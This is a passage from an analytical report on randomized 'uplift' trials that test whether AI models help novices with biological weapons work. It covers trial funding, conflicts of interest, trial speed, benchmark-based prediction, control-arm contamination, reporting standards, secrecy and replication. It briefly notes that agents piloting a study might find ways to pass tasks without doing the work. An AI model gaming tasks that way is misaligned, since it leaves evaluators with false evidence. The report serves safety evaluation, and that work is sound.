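| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Complying with ethics rules | 1.0 |

Funding ranked well above finding collaborators as an obstacle, and finding collaborators was the closest item to the shortage of talent that Righetti describes. One researcher lost a major grant and had to abandon a fully planned study of how people work with AI. The study would have cost $300,000, less than a sixth of what Active Site spent. Another researcher estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000, which helps explain why researchers often prefer benchmarks when they need to publish.

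The survey is only indirect evidence about large trials, because about 70% of the respondents worked in universities and the questions covered all research with human participants, including interviews and small surveys. Lack of time, the highest-rated barrier, is also partly a staffing problem, because a good operations team would free up researchers' time. Both accounts can be true, since a university researcher without a major funder runs out of money first, while an organization with a few million dollars may struggle to find people who can run the trial.

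Higher salaries could solve some of the staffing problem. Four people at the top of Active Site's advertised range would together earn $320,000 a year, so doubling their pay would add about 17% to the cost of a $1.9 million trial. Senior staff presumably earn more. But hardly anyone has experience with these trials, and higher salaries can't quickly change that. Of the 16 experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, ten had worked on only one uplift study. Righetti is probably right about well-funded groups that want to start a large trial soon.

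### Who could pay

AI developers are the obvious source of money for trials, since they build the models and can easily afford to test them. But they also benefit if a trial finds no danger. This conflict of interest is clearest when a developer tests its own product, as Amazon did. Gupta and colleagues worked at Amazon or at Nemesys Insights, a firm that supplied the weapons expertise. Amazon published an unfavorable result, but only after changing the model. An interviewee in the study by Bo and colleagues warned that AI companies have a business incentive to make their models look robust, and that people trust the companies' evidence too readily because the companies employ such good scientists.

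Righetti suggests that companies pool their contributions. Pooling makes it harder for one company to control a trial, but a conflict of interest remains because all of them would welcome evidence that AI is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, funded Active Site's trial along with two philanthropic organizations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say that the advisory board, which included representatives of the Forum and Sentinel Bio, authorized publication. The researchers declare no competing interests, and the blinded assessment and registered analysis would have made it difficult for a funder to influence the result. A funder could still influence the choice of research question or whether the results are published.

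Suppression of results is a realistic concern. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One expert said that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but that the more they need the developer, the harder it is to get one. A small nonprofit that relies on a company for both money and access to an unreleased model is in a weak position to insist on such a contract.

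Righetti would like government AI safety institutes to run or support trials. Governments do not sell the models, and they can handle information too dangerous to publish. But a government may want its country's AI industry to grow, or may keep an embarrassing result secret on security grounds.

Philanthropic funders have no product to protect either. But those that specialize in biosecurity have usually already concluded that the danger is serious, and a series of null results would weaken the case for their work. This may influence researchers who hope for another grant. Sentinel Bio's support for Active Site is a modest counterexample, since Active Site's trial found no significant benefit from AI and was published anyway.

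Bo and colleagues suggest using nonprofits as neutral intermediaries between companies and researchers. This would work better if developers paid into a common fund and had no say over which trials it supported or when the results came out. Developers would still have to provide access to their models, so the agreement would need to cover that too.

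## Can trials keep up with new models?

Active Site's laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year. Sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their preprint 180 days later, on February 18, 2026. Righetti writes in his METR post that four new frontier models launched during the trial. He adds that AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

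The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a rough idea of how far models moved in that time:

| Date | Stage of the trial | A leading model at the time | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | First session | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 22, 2025 | Last session | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| February 18, 2026 | Preprint | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
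| June 30, 2026 | Four months after the preprint | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |

GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. The lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The trial's sessions alone took longer than that, and the preprint came out about 34 weeks after the first session.

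Counting how often a new model takes the lead somewhat exaggerates how fast evidence goes out of date. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by only half a point, and the uncertainty interval around each score is nine or ten points wide. The overall trend, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024, is a better guide. But it tracks general ability, so it doesn't measure how much more help a new model gives in a laboratory.

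### What an old result is still good for

The control arm's results depend on the people, the tasks and the internet, but not on any model, so they should go out of date slowly. Someone planning a trial in 2027 can still use the finding that 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks without AI. But the figure will gradually become less realistic, because the control arm went without even the AI summaries in search results, and fewer people do that each year. Paskov and colleagues note that the relevant comparison shifts as AI becomes part of everyday tools and open-source models improve.

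A baseline group without AI helps evaluators notice gains that build up over several models. One expert described a "boiling frog" problem to Paskov and colleagues, in which the reference point changes so gradually that people overlook a large change in absolute ability. Suppose evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, and each raises novices' success rate by a factor of 1.2. No single comparison looks alarming, but after five releases the rate is about 2.5 times what it was (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Comparing novices who use the latest model with novices who have no AI would reveal the whole increase.

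The result for the model arm also still holds for the models that participants used, and it can reassure developers of weaker models. If a small model does worse than o3 on every relevant test, it probably won't help novices more than the 2025 models did.

The trial also has lasting value as a check on benchmarks, because it showed that a high score on a written test does not prove that a model gives novices practical help. The result seems to have reduced disagreement about the danger too. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of biological risk varied notably less after respondents saw the result. But respondents also saw one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the convergence.

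### Why an old result cannot clear a newer model

Evidence that a model is dangerous stays relevant for longer than evidence that it is safe. If a 2025 model had made novices five times as likely to succeed, evaluators could reasonably assume that its more capable successors would help at least as much, unless the developer had removed the relevant knowledge or added safeguards. They couldn't assume that a null result would also hold for a successor, because the newer model may have overcome whatever limited the older one.

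One such limit is wrong advice, which probably held novices back in the DNA task. Hong and colleagues point out that specialized systems such as Biomni Lab, released after their study, make significantly fewer errors in analyzing sequences and generating protocols. Such a system could change the result of the task even if participants' manual skill did not improve.

People also change. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that even a repeat with the same participants six months later would be hard to compare, because they would be more familiar with language models. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they will do in a few years, when they are much better at using it. A trial measures the first, but a developer planning a release often needs to know the second. Researchers could get closer to the second by training participants for several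 months before the trial, but this would delay the results even further.

### A trial every six months

Righetti does not think developers can run a trial for every release. In his METR post, he proposes that they keep testing each new model on benchmarks, while a separate series of trials runs about twice a year at first, and later more often. Each trial would cover several models, and its results would help evaluators judge how much the benchmark scores mean.

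Suppose a trial finds little uplift from a model that scores 50% on a virology test. If the developer's next model scores 51%, the developer has some reason to think the finding still applies. If it scores 75%, the developer has much less reason to think so and might add safeguards until the next trial is finished. But if the test is saturated, with both models scoring near the maximum, similar scores are weak evidence that the new model is no more helpful than the old one.

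The schedule also leaves a longer gap than "every six months" suggests. At Active Site's pace, results appear about eight months after the first session. If a new set of results then came out every six months, the latest evidence would be eight months old on publication and almost 14 months old just before the next set replaced it. At 14 index points a year, models would have gained between 9 and 16 points in the meantime. (GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 or 9 points apart.)

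Faster analysis would help. If researchers ran eight weeks of sessions and took one month to analyze the results, the evidence would be between three and nine months old. Righetti thinks researchers can shorten the timeline without losing rigor, now that they know more about running such studies, and developers could see the main results before the paper is written. Active Site's job adverts suggest that it may already be running trials at least twice a year. But the eight weeks of sessions are hard to shorten, because participants need that time to learn, and most did not finish even with eight weeks.

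### A trial that keeps recruiting

Righetti's METR post suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. New participants would keep joining, and researchers would observe their performance as developers released new models. The laboratory, staff and tasks would already be in place, so researchers could test a new model without first setting up a trial.

A continuous trial would still have to wait for its participants. Someone who starts on the day a model comes out finishes eight weeks later, and by then the typical leading model has been overtaken. The trial would also need enough people. Active Site had 77 in its model arm over eight weeks, less than a third of the 250 or so needed to detect a doubling of the success rate. At that rate, a continuous trial would need six months to gather enough people for one model, and the lead would probably change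 three or four times in that period.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by combining the results for several models. They would learn how much AI in general helped over those months, which is useful for tracking a trend but not for deciding whether to release the newest model. A larger laboratory could test more people at once but would cost more.

Reusing old control participants to save money would bias the comparison. Suppose 6.6% of the control arm succeeds in the first half of a year and 10% in the second, because later recruits are better prepared. Researchers add a model to the trial in the second half, and 12% of the participants who use it succeed. The risk ratio is 1.2 compared with control participants from the same months, but about 1.45 compared with the whole year's control arm, which averages 8.3% if the two halves are equal in size. Researchers can avoid this bias by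 continuing to assign new people to the control arm and comparing only people who took part at the same time, but then they can't reuse most of their old data.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues would use past trials to predict the uplift of models that nobody has tested with people. They propose a regression of this form:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, BM₁ to BMₙ are scores on different benchmarks, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. With those weights, they can predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores within minutes. Evaluators would run human trials only as spot checks, or when the prediction passed a threshold set in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues call this an initial step and intend it for minor versions of a model. They would choose different benchmarks for different dangers, such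 as biology exams for biological risk and coding tests for cyberattacks.

Their review of past studies provides enough figures for a small example. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives three uplift ratios for a task about reconstructing a virus. The table pairs them with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which stands in for a single benchmark, and with ratios from Anthropic's trials of bioweapon acquisition plans:

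| Model | Index score | Uplift, virus task | Uplift, planning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 1.32 | 1.5 (2.1 in another trial) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 1.97 | no figure |

The straight line that best fits the three virus results is:

U = −7.52 + 0.0637 × (index score)

Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 161.0 on the index, so its predicted uplift is about 2.7, which sounds plausible. This is below the ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern, so an evaluator relying only on this prediction would not run a trial.

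The prediction is almost useless, because three results are enough to draw a line but not to show how far a new result might fall from it. The usual 95% prediction interval runs from about −9 to 14, which includes both a harmless model and one far above the threshold. (A ratio can't be negative, so the negative values only show how little the data constrain the answer.) Adding a second benchmark would make things worse, because the equation would then have three numbers to estimate from three results. It would nearly always fit them perfectly, even if neither benchmark had anything to do with uplift.

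A line through the planning results, 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, is about 12 times as steep and predicts an uplift of nearly 17 for Fable 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has ratios of 1.32, 1.5 and 2.1 in three studies. Its benchmark score was the same each time, so no regression on benchmark scores could explain the differences. They must come from the tasks, participants, graders or chance.

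More trials would improve the predictions, but slowly. If future results scatter around the line by about 0.3, roughly as much as these three do, then after 20 results the prediction for a model in the middle of the tested range would still be uncertain by about 0.65 either way. At two trials a year with two models each, getting 20 results would take five years. Evaluators mostly want predictions for the newest model, which is usually beyond the tested range. For laboratory work, they would start from two published trials that used different tasks, one of which gave participants several models at once.

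Uplift may also not increase linearly. If novices fail because a model gets one essential step wrong, uplift could stay low through several generations and then jump when a model gets that step right. A regression on the earlier results would predict low uplift for the new model, so evaluators relying on it would not run the trial that could have caught the change. The method may eventually be useful for small updates to well-tested models. For now, evaluators would do better to run a trial whenever benchmark scores rise substantially than to try to predict uplift.

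### Staged releases as experiments

Companies often release a product in stages because they can't serve everyone at once. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed sees this as a missed opportunity. If people in one region get a model a month before people in another, for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers can compare the two groups during that month. Economists call this a natural experiment. It costs little and needs no recruitment, and the participants are real users.

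The method works much better for studying programming or office work than weapons. Researchers can count the software that people finish, but they can't observe how many people in each region are secretly planning an attack, and attempts are too rare for a comparison to show anything. They could study something harmless, such as how quickly new students learn laboratory techniques at universities that get a model at different times. But a gap of a few weeks might be too short to reveal a difference, and students still waiting for one model can usually use a competitor's.

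Access must also be unrelated to ability. If paying customers get the model first, they may do better because they are more experienced. The biggest drawback for safety is that the experiment begins at release, so a company would discover a dangerous effect only after giving the model to thousands of people.

### Simulated users

AI agents, which can repeat a written task hundreds of times in a day, could replace some participants. The AI company expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using them in pilot studies, where they could quickly reveal confusing instructions or ways to pass a task without doing the work. Researchers could also simulate users ranging from complete beginners to graduate students and see how the results changed.

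Making a capable model behave like a beginner is much harder. An agent playing a novice may ask better questions than a real novice because it can identify what matters, or it may make mistakes that no human would. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend using simulated users to complement, not replace, research with people.

Researchers could use Active Site's records to check the simulations. They could have agents play novices who consult the same 2025 models, then see whether the agents fail as often as the real participants did and for the same reasons. They could also send the participants' prompts to newer models, which avoids simulating a user. This works best for the first message in a conversation, because once the new model gives a different answer, nobody knows what the participant would have written next.

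### Can a developer undo a release?

Trial results that arrive after a model's release are useful only if the developer can still act on them. In his METR post, Righetti explicitly makes this a condition of his proposal to run trials every six months. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows danger. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. His argument does not apply to releases a company cannot reverse, to dangers too serious to accept even for a few months, or to trials that are too far apart.

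Open-weight models don't meet the condition. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards. A developer would need results from the trial, or other convincing evidence, before publishing the weights.

Even for a hosted model, tightening safeguards later has limits. Anyone who has already received dangerous instructions keeps them, and new safeguards take time to build. Righetti estimates that recent filters for questions about weapons took teams of engineers months to develop, so he wants companies to build and test them before a trial shows that they are necessary. Otherwise, a company might be unable to respond for months after learning of a danger.

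Competing open-weight models shorten the time developers have to act on a trial's results. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The true delay may be longer, because Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 index points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.4, slightly above GPT-5 and every other model in Active Site's trial. If that trial had found a serious danger, developers would have had only two months after the preprint to tighten safeguards on GPT-5 before a downloadable model with similar general ability made those safeguards much less useful.

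The delay could also let evaluators finish a trial before an equivalent open-weight model appears. If they started as soon as a leading closed model came out and reported within three months, the open-weight model's developer would probably have the result in time to consider it before publishing the weights. But Active Site took eight months from its first session to its preprint, so evaluators would have to work far faster, with the laboratory, tasks and participants ready before the closed model's release.

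## Can trials be repeated and compared across developers?

A higher risk ratio in one developer's trial does not necessarily mean that its model is more dangerous than another developer's. Two equally careful trials of the same model could produce ratios of 1.6 and 2.6 if their participants differed in experience with chatbots, or if one control arm had better tools than the other.

Published trials differ in nearly everything that could affect the result. The table compares the trials that Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues describe with OpenAI's trial from 2024:

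| | Active Site: laboratory work | Scale AI and SecureBio: biology questions | Amazon: attack plans | OpenAI: research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 adults new to the techniques | 57 novices, 47 of whom could program | 527 people, usually with some coursework but no degree in the field | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | 90 minutes for a short question, up to 13 hours for the longest task | 6 hours, plus 4 for one group | Up to 5 hours |
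| Scoring | Scientists who did not know the arm | Mostly the rules of existing benchmarks | 4 to 6 experts per plan who did not know the arm | A consultancy that did not know the arm |
| AI | Several leading models | Several leading models | One unreleased model | GPT-4 |
| Safeguards | Separate filters off | On | Not yet strengthened for release | Off for biologists, on for students |
| Control arm | Internet without chatbots, AI summaries or help from other people | Internet | Ordinary search engine | Internet |

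The first two trials used several of the same models, including o3, but one found no significant difference in finished laboratory work and the other found large gains on most written questions. A ranking of models by their uplift figures would therefore put the same models near both the top and the bottom.

Some differences between trials are hard to record in a table. Everyone in the laboratory trial took a four-hour course on language models, whereas most teams in RAND's 2024 planning trial included someone already familiar with them. Two panels of experts may also mark the same plan differently. Developers could find out how much this matters by having each panel mark a sample of the plans the other panel marked, without telling either panel where the plans came from.

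Organizations even define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI, while AISI uses it for help that AI could give people with harmful intentions. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

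### What practitioners find difficult

The best account of these problems comes from Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and revised their paper in May 2026. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, that ranged in size from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. Most of the practitioners worked in the United States. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about what goes wrong in developers' own trials.

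Paskov and colleagues sorted what they heard into nine challenges and judged how well established trial methods cope with each. The last column gives a main remedy for each challenge:

| Challenge | Do established methods cope? | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to harm | Mostly | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choosing a control arm when AI is everywhere | Not well enough | Agreed baselines and controls |
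| Recruiting the people who matter | Mostly | Natural experiments during staged releases |
| Uneven and changing skill with AI | Not well enough | Measuring skill and offering training |
| Models that change during the study | Little precedent | Fixed model versions |
| Help and AI use that cross between arms | Not well enough | Monitoring and separation |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Not well enough | Statistical analysis afterwards |
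| Missing documentation | Mostly | Advisory boards and tiered access to details |
| Applying results to other models and later years | Mostly | Most of the remedies above |

Their ninth proposal is to use AI in the research, for instance by having agents pilot a study before people take part. The ratings are the researchers' judgment, and "mostly" may be too high a rating for the last row. Researchers in other fields know how to think about whether a result generalizes, but few have to do so for a product that changes every few weeks.

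### Models that change during a trial

Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change between a trial's first participant and its last, because its developer can change the model, its filters, its tools or its hidden instructions without telling anyone. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model started refusing many more requests while a team was still designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

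Suppose 10% of novices succeed without a model, 30% succeed with the original version of a model, and 14% succeed with an updated version that refuses more often. If half the participants take part before the update and half after it, the model arm's success rate is 22%. The published risk ratio is then 2.2, although the true ratio is 3 for the old version and 1.4 for the new one.

A trial whose model is updated partway through can still have internal validity. If the update reaches the whole model arm at once and both arms take part over the same period, the comparison between them remains fair, although it measures the effect of a changing product. In the laboratory trial, the whole model arm was deliberately given GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. An update that reaches only some participants is a bigger problem, because people in the same arm then receive different treatments.

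The obvious remedy is for the developer to guarantee that the model, including its filters and tools, won't change until the trial ends. Researchers can also check for changes by sending the same harmless test prompts at intervals. If the refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%, comparing two rounds of about 140 prompts each would detect the change 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. These checks cost almost nothing compared with a trial, and a fixed benchmark is well suited to them.

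### AI in the search results

Control participants can usually use the internet, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now build in AI answers and websites publish text written by AI. Anthropic tried to avoid this by allowing its control group only "2023 level" online resources. It is hard to recreate the internet of an earlier year, though, because researchers can switch off AI summaries or block certain sites but can't easily remove every page that a chatbot wrote.

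Whether the control group can use AI search summaries affects the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI, 14% with the summaries, and 20% with the model under test. A developer that blocks the summaries will report a risk ratio of 2, and one that allows them will report about 1.4. The larger ratio measures how much AI has changed what novices can do, but the smaller one is more useful for deciding whether to release the model, because an attacker can already use the summaries. A developer that reports only one ratio should explain why it chose that comparison.

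Participants may also use a forbidden chatbot at home. The experts suggested restricted laptops, blocked sites and an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit breaking the rules without losing their pay. Bonuses encourage people to try as hard as a real attacker might, but they also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

Excluding the people who confess could undo the random assignment, so it is safer to keep everyone in their assigned arm and use the confessions to correct the estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this correction as a secondary analysis:

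effect of using the model = difference between the arms / (share of the model arm using it − share of the control arm using it)

In the imaginary trial at the start of this report, 20 of the 100 control participants secretly used the model, which shrank the measured difference between the arms from 10 percentage points to 8. If everyone in the model arm used the model, dividing by the difference in usage rates recovers the true effect, 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10 points. This correction works only if enough of the control participants who used the model admit it, and if being assigned to an arm affects participants' results only by changing whether they use the model.

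### Participants who help one another

Someone in the model arm may explain a useful trick to a friend in the control arm, who then benefits from the model without using it. This shrinks the measured difference between the arms, and is especially likely when companies recruit their own staff. Participants can also harm one another's results. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a participant who contaminates a shared laboratory cabinet and ruins the samples of whoever uses it next.

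Researchers can keep the arms apart by scheduling them at different times or by recruiting people who don't know each other. Otherwise they can randomly assign whole groups, such as classes, so that friends are in the same arm. That makes a trial less precise because people in a group tend to get similar results. The usual formula for the number of independent participants that a grouped trial is worth is:

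effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the size of each group, and ρ is how alike people in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 200 people in groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the trial has about as much statistical power as one with 105 independent participants (200 / 1.9). That loss is a problem when a trial already has little power to detect a doubling.

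Strict separation also makes a trial less realistic, since real attackers may work in groups. A better design for studying groups would assign participants to teams and count each team as one participant, as RAND's planning trial did. However, 15 teams of three would then provide 15 results instead of 45.

### Uneven skill with AI

The two developers' ratios, 1.6 and 2.6, could differ solely because their participants have different amounts of experience with chatbots. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model, whatever their experience with chatbots. With the model, 12% of inexperienced chatbot users and 30% of practiced ones succeed. If a fifth of the first developer's participants are practiced, 15.6% of its model arm will succeed. If four fifths of the second developer's participants are practiced, 26.4% will. The ratios would differ this much even if neither developer made a mistake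 and random assignment worked perfectly in both trials.

Both developers can largely solve this problem by reporting results separately for inexperienced and practiced users, because readers can then recalculate the overall figure for any mix of the two. With equal numbers of each, both trials would give a success rate of 21% and a ratio of 2.1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring people's skill with AI before assigning them to arms and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, balancing the arms within each skill level.

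Training narrows the gap between participants but may introduce another difference between the arms. If only the model arm takes a course that uses biology examples, participants in that arm may learn some biology from it. Giving both arms the same course, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids this. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use a model less than researchers expect, though some rely on it so heavily that they forget they can search the web.

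### What the proposed standards would fix

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Readers can't compare trials without these details, and reporting standards are the easiest way to get them.

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a full level of compliance. Among other things, developers should name the exact model version, say which safeguards were active and describe the graders. But these criteria cover chemical and biological benchmarks, while the advice on uplift trials is in an appendix and labeled preliminary. Under that advice, evaluators should report how they recruited participants, what AI training and tools they provided,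 and how they dealt with cheating. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed trial could meet every criterion.

Medicine has older rules for randomized trials. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting results, and SPIRIT is one for the plan that researchers write beforehand. Each has an extension for medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, covering details such as the version of the algorithm and how people interact with it. An uplift trial could adopt most of these rules now, including the diagram that accounts for everyone who joined, dropped out or finished. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the AI extensions assume a treatment that stays the same and a setting with established regulators. The extensions also give little guidance on participants who use AI without permission.

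*Principles and Guidelines*, from 2026, tries to fill these gaps and covers design as well as reporting. Four of its five principles are long-established kinds of validity: construct, internal, external and statistical (whether the data are strong enough for the claim). The fifth is that outsiders should be able to see, check and repeat the work. Its 33 guidelines turn these principles into instructions, including the strict 0.005 significance level for new claims. Another instruction is to give the control arm the same interface as the model arm, with the AI features disabled, so that a better layout doesn't count as help from the model.

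Its most useful idea may be a standard sentence for stating a result. For the laboratory trial, the sentence would be roughly: "Among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, assignment to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks; applying this to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence." A developer that had to report results this way would find it hard to claim simply that its model "provides no uplift".

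Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as their authors acknowledge. They also doubt that a reduced version would work, because a strength in one area cannot make up for a flaw in another. That is true of a fatal flaw, such as a control arm that used the model throughout, but it's a less convincing reason against partial adoption. A small team that can't follow every guideline would still do better with blinded graders and a fixed model version than with neither.

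Developers can also run similar trials but apply different rules to the results, a problem that Amazon's criteria fix. Gupta and colleagues divide the criteria into who may take part, what kinds of attack the trial covers, and how large an improvement counts. The three parts are separate, so another developer could use Amazon's definition of a non-expert with its own tasks.

Copying the numerical limits would be riskier. Gupta and colleagues chose two of them in discussion with experts. One requires more than 70% of model-assisted plans to involve technical instruction from the model. In Amazon's trial at least 96% did in every domain, so this limit can no longer distinguish between domains. Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate the limits as models improve, but each change makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

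Comparisons with experts also need rules. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models and found that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough. This matters for Zhang and colleagues' trial, where experts had much less time per question than novices.

### Should everyone use the same task?

Using the same task, control arm and model version would remove many of the differences between trials. Standardizing each of these also has drawbacks, which are greatest for the task.

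Once hundreds of people have attempted a task, some may discuss it online, where later control participants could find the solution, as a few did with benchmark questions in Zhang and colleagues' study. The task could also enter a model's training data, deliberately or not, and the model might then help people more with that task without being more helpful in general. If attackers came to rely on agents or automated laboratories, results from a standard task built around manual work would still be comparable, but they would no longer measure the current danger. A single shared task would also cover only one route to harm, and an expert warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

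A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to include one short common task in every trial and choose the rest freely. The common task would work like the questions exam boards repeat to compare candidates from different years. If 30% of one control arm completes it and 45% of another does, the second group is probably more able or has better tools, and readers can allow for this when they compare the main results. Evaluators could keep the task secret and replace it every year or two, using both the old and new versions in one trial so that results from before and after the change can be compared.

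A standard control arm is easier to defend, because its main drawback is gradually becoming unrealistic. A control arm without AI is useful for measuring long-term change, but trials that inform releases also need one whose participants can use whatever AI tools are freely available at the time. Few trials have the resources for both, so developers should at least agree on which one to use for which decision.

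Using a fixed model version has the fewest drawbacks during a trial. Afterwards, the developer has to keep the old model running for anyone who wants to repeat the study. Keeping it available, possibly with its safeguards removed, creates a security risk, which secure access for approved researchers would reduce. The public product will also have changed by then, so a fixed version is more useful for checking an old result than for judging the current model.

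### What secrecy hides

Evaluators have good reason to withhold parts of a biological trial, because a full description of the tasks, the participants' mistakes and the model's best answers could help an attacker. But a developer can give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing result, and an outsider can't tell whether safety was the real reason.

Selective publication can seriously mislead readers even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a developer runs five small trials of a model that truly adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, each with a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the five estimates will be about 4 points on average, so a developer that publishes only that one will typically report less than half of the real effect. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years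 before the drug left the market.

Preregistration makes this harder by putting the plan on record before the results exist. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it, and recommends that they do. It also cites evidence that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, though researchers who have used it generally recommend it. But a requirement from journals and conferences would have little effect on developers, because they usually publish safety results in their own reports.

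Publishing a trial's plan could reveal hazardous details. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from it in the report. Confidential preregistration would extend this proposal to the trial plan. Before recruiting anyone, the developer would give the institute its tasks, number of participants, primary outcome and the largest uplift it considers acceptable. The institute would publish only that the trial exists and when it should end. Later it would confirm whether the developer had followed the plan and whether the result was within the limit.

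Registering trial plans confidentially with an institute would protect the dangerous details while letting outsiders count the trials that never reported a result. It would also let the institute detect undisclosed changes to the plan. Hong and colleagues lowered one success threshold after their trial had ended and said so, but a developer working in secret could do the same without telling anyone. A developer could still run an unregistered trial first and register only the one it expected to go well. To prevent this, the institute would need access to the developer's records, or a rule that unregistered trials don't count as evidence of safety.

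Secret materials also conflict with the four levels of openness in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and materials, then have someone verify them, and finally have others repeat the work. A biosecurity trial may have to skip the second level, but it should still get credit for the third if a trusted institute has checked everything. Paskov and colleagues' proposal for tiered access, which gives approved readers more detail, would make that check possible.

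### Has anyone repeated a trial?

No independent team appears to have replicated an uplift trial of a dangerous capability. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a repeat of the laboratory trial, the repeat was still hypothetical. Active Site may be running further trials, but a repeat by the same team in the same laboratory would share any mistakes in the first trial's tasks or procedures.

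Researchers at SecureBio and RAND did something close to a check of the existing data when they recoded the laboratory trial's notebooks. The recoding cut the number of people counted as choosing the right DNA pieces by about 40%. The main result did not depend on that count, but such a large correction is a good reason to let other people examine the records. RAND's and OpenAI's early planning and research trials both found no statistically significant benefit from 2023 models. Because their participants and tasks were so different, each trial only weakly supports the other's result, and both could have missed a real effect.

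An independent team may be hard to find. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the field "still kind of small", and the same names recur. Hong, the first author of the laboratory trial, is also an author of the interview study. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, is the corresponding author of STREAM. Experience with real trials improves standards, but an outsider might question assumptions that members of the group share.

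A replication should also be larger than the original. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that in the social and behavioral sciences, effects in replications are typically less than half the size first reported. The most promising result in the laboratory trial was for growing cells. If the true effect is half the size measured, a replication would need about 650 people per arm to detect it with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level.

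Few funders would pay for 1,300 people to test models from 2025, and the developers may have stopped offering those models. The control arm is a better candidate to repeat, because it needs no model and later trials can use the result. If a second laboratory gave 150 beginners the same tasks and internet access, and 20% completed all three core tasks instead of 6.6%, that would show that the figure depends heavily on the participants or the laboratory. Evaluators would then have to be much more careful about comparing any two trials.

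## Do developers and governments rely on trials today?

AI developers define their danger thresholds by what a model would enable people to do, so an uplift trial seems the natural way to test whether a model has reached one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

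- CB-1: The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. This threshold concerns known weapons.
- CB-2: The model can stand in for the few leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

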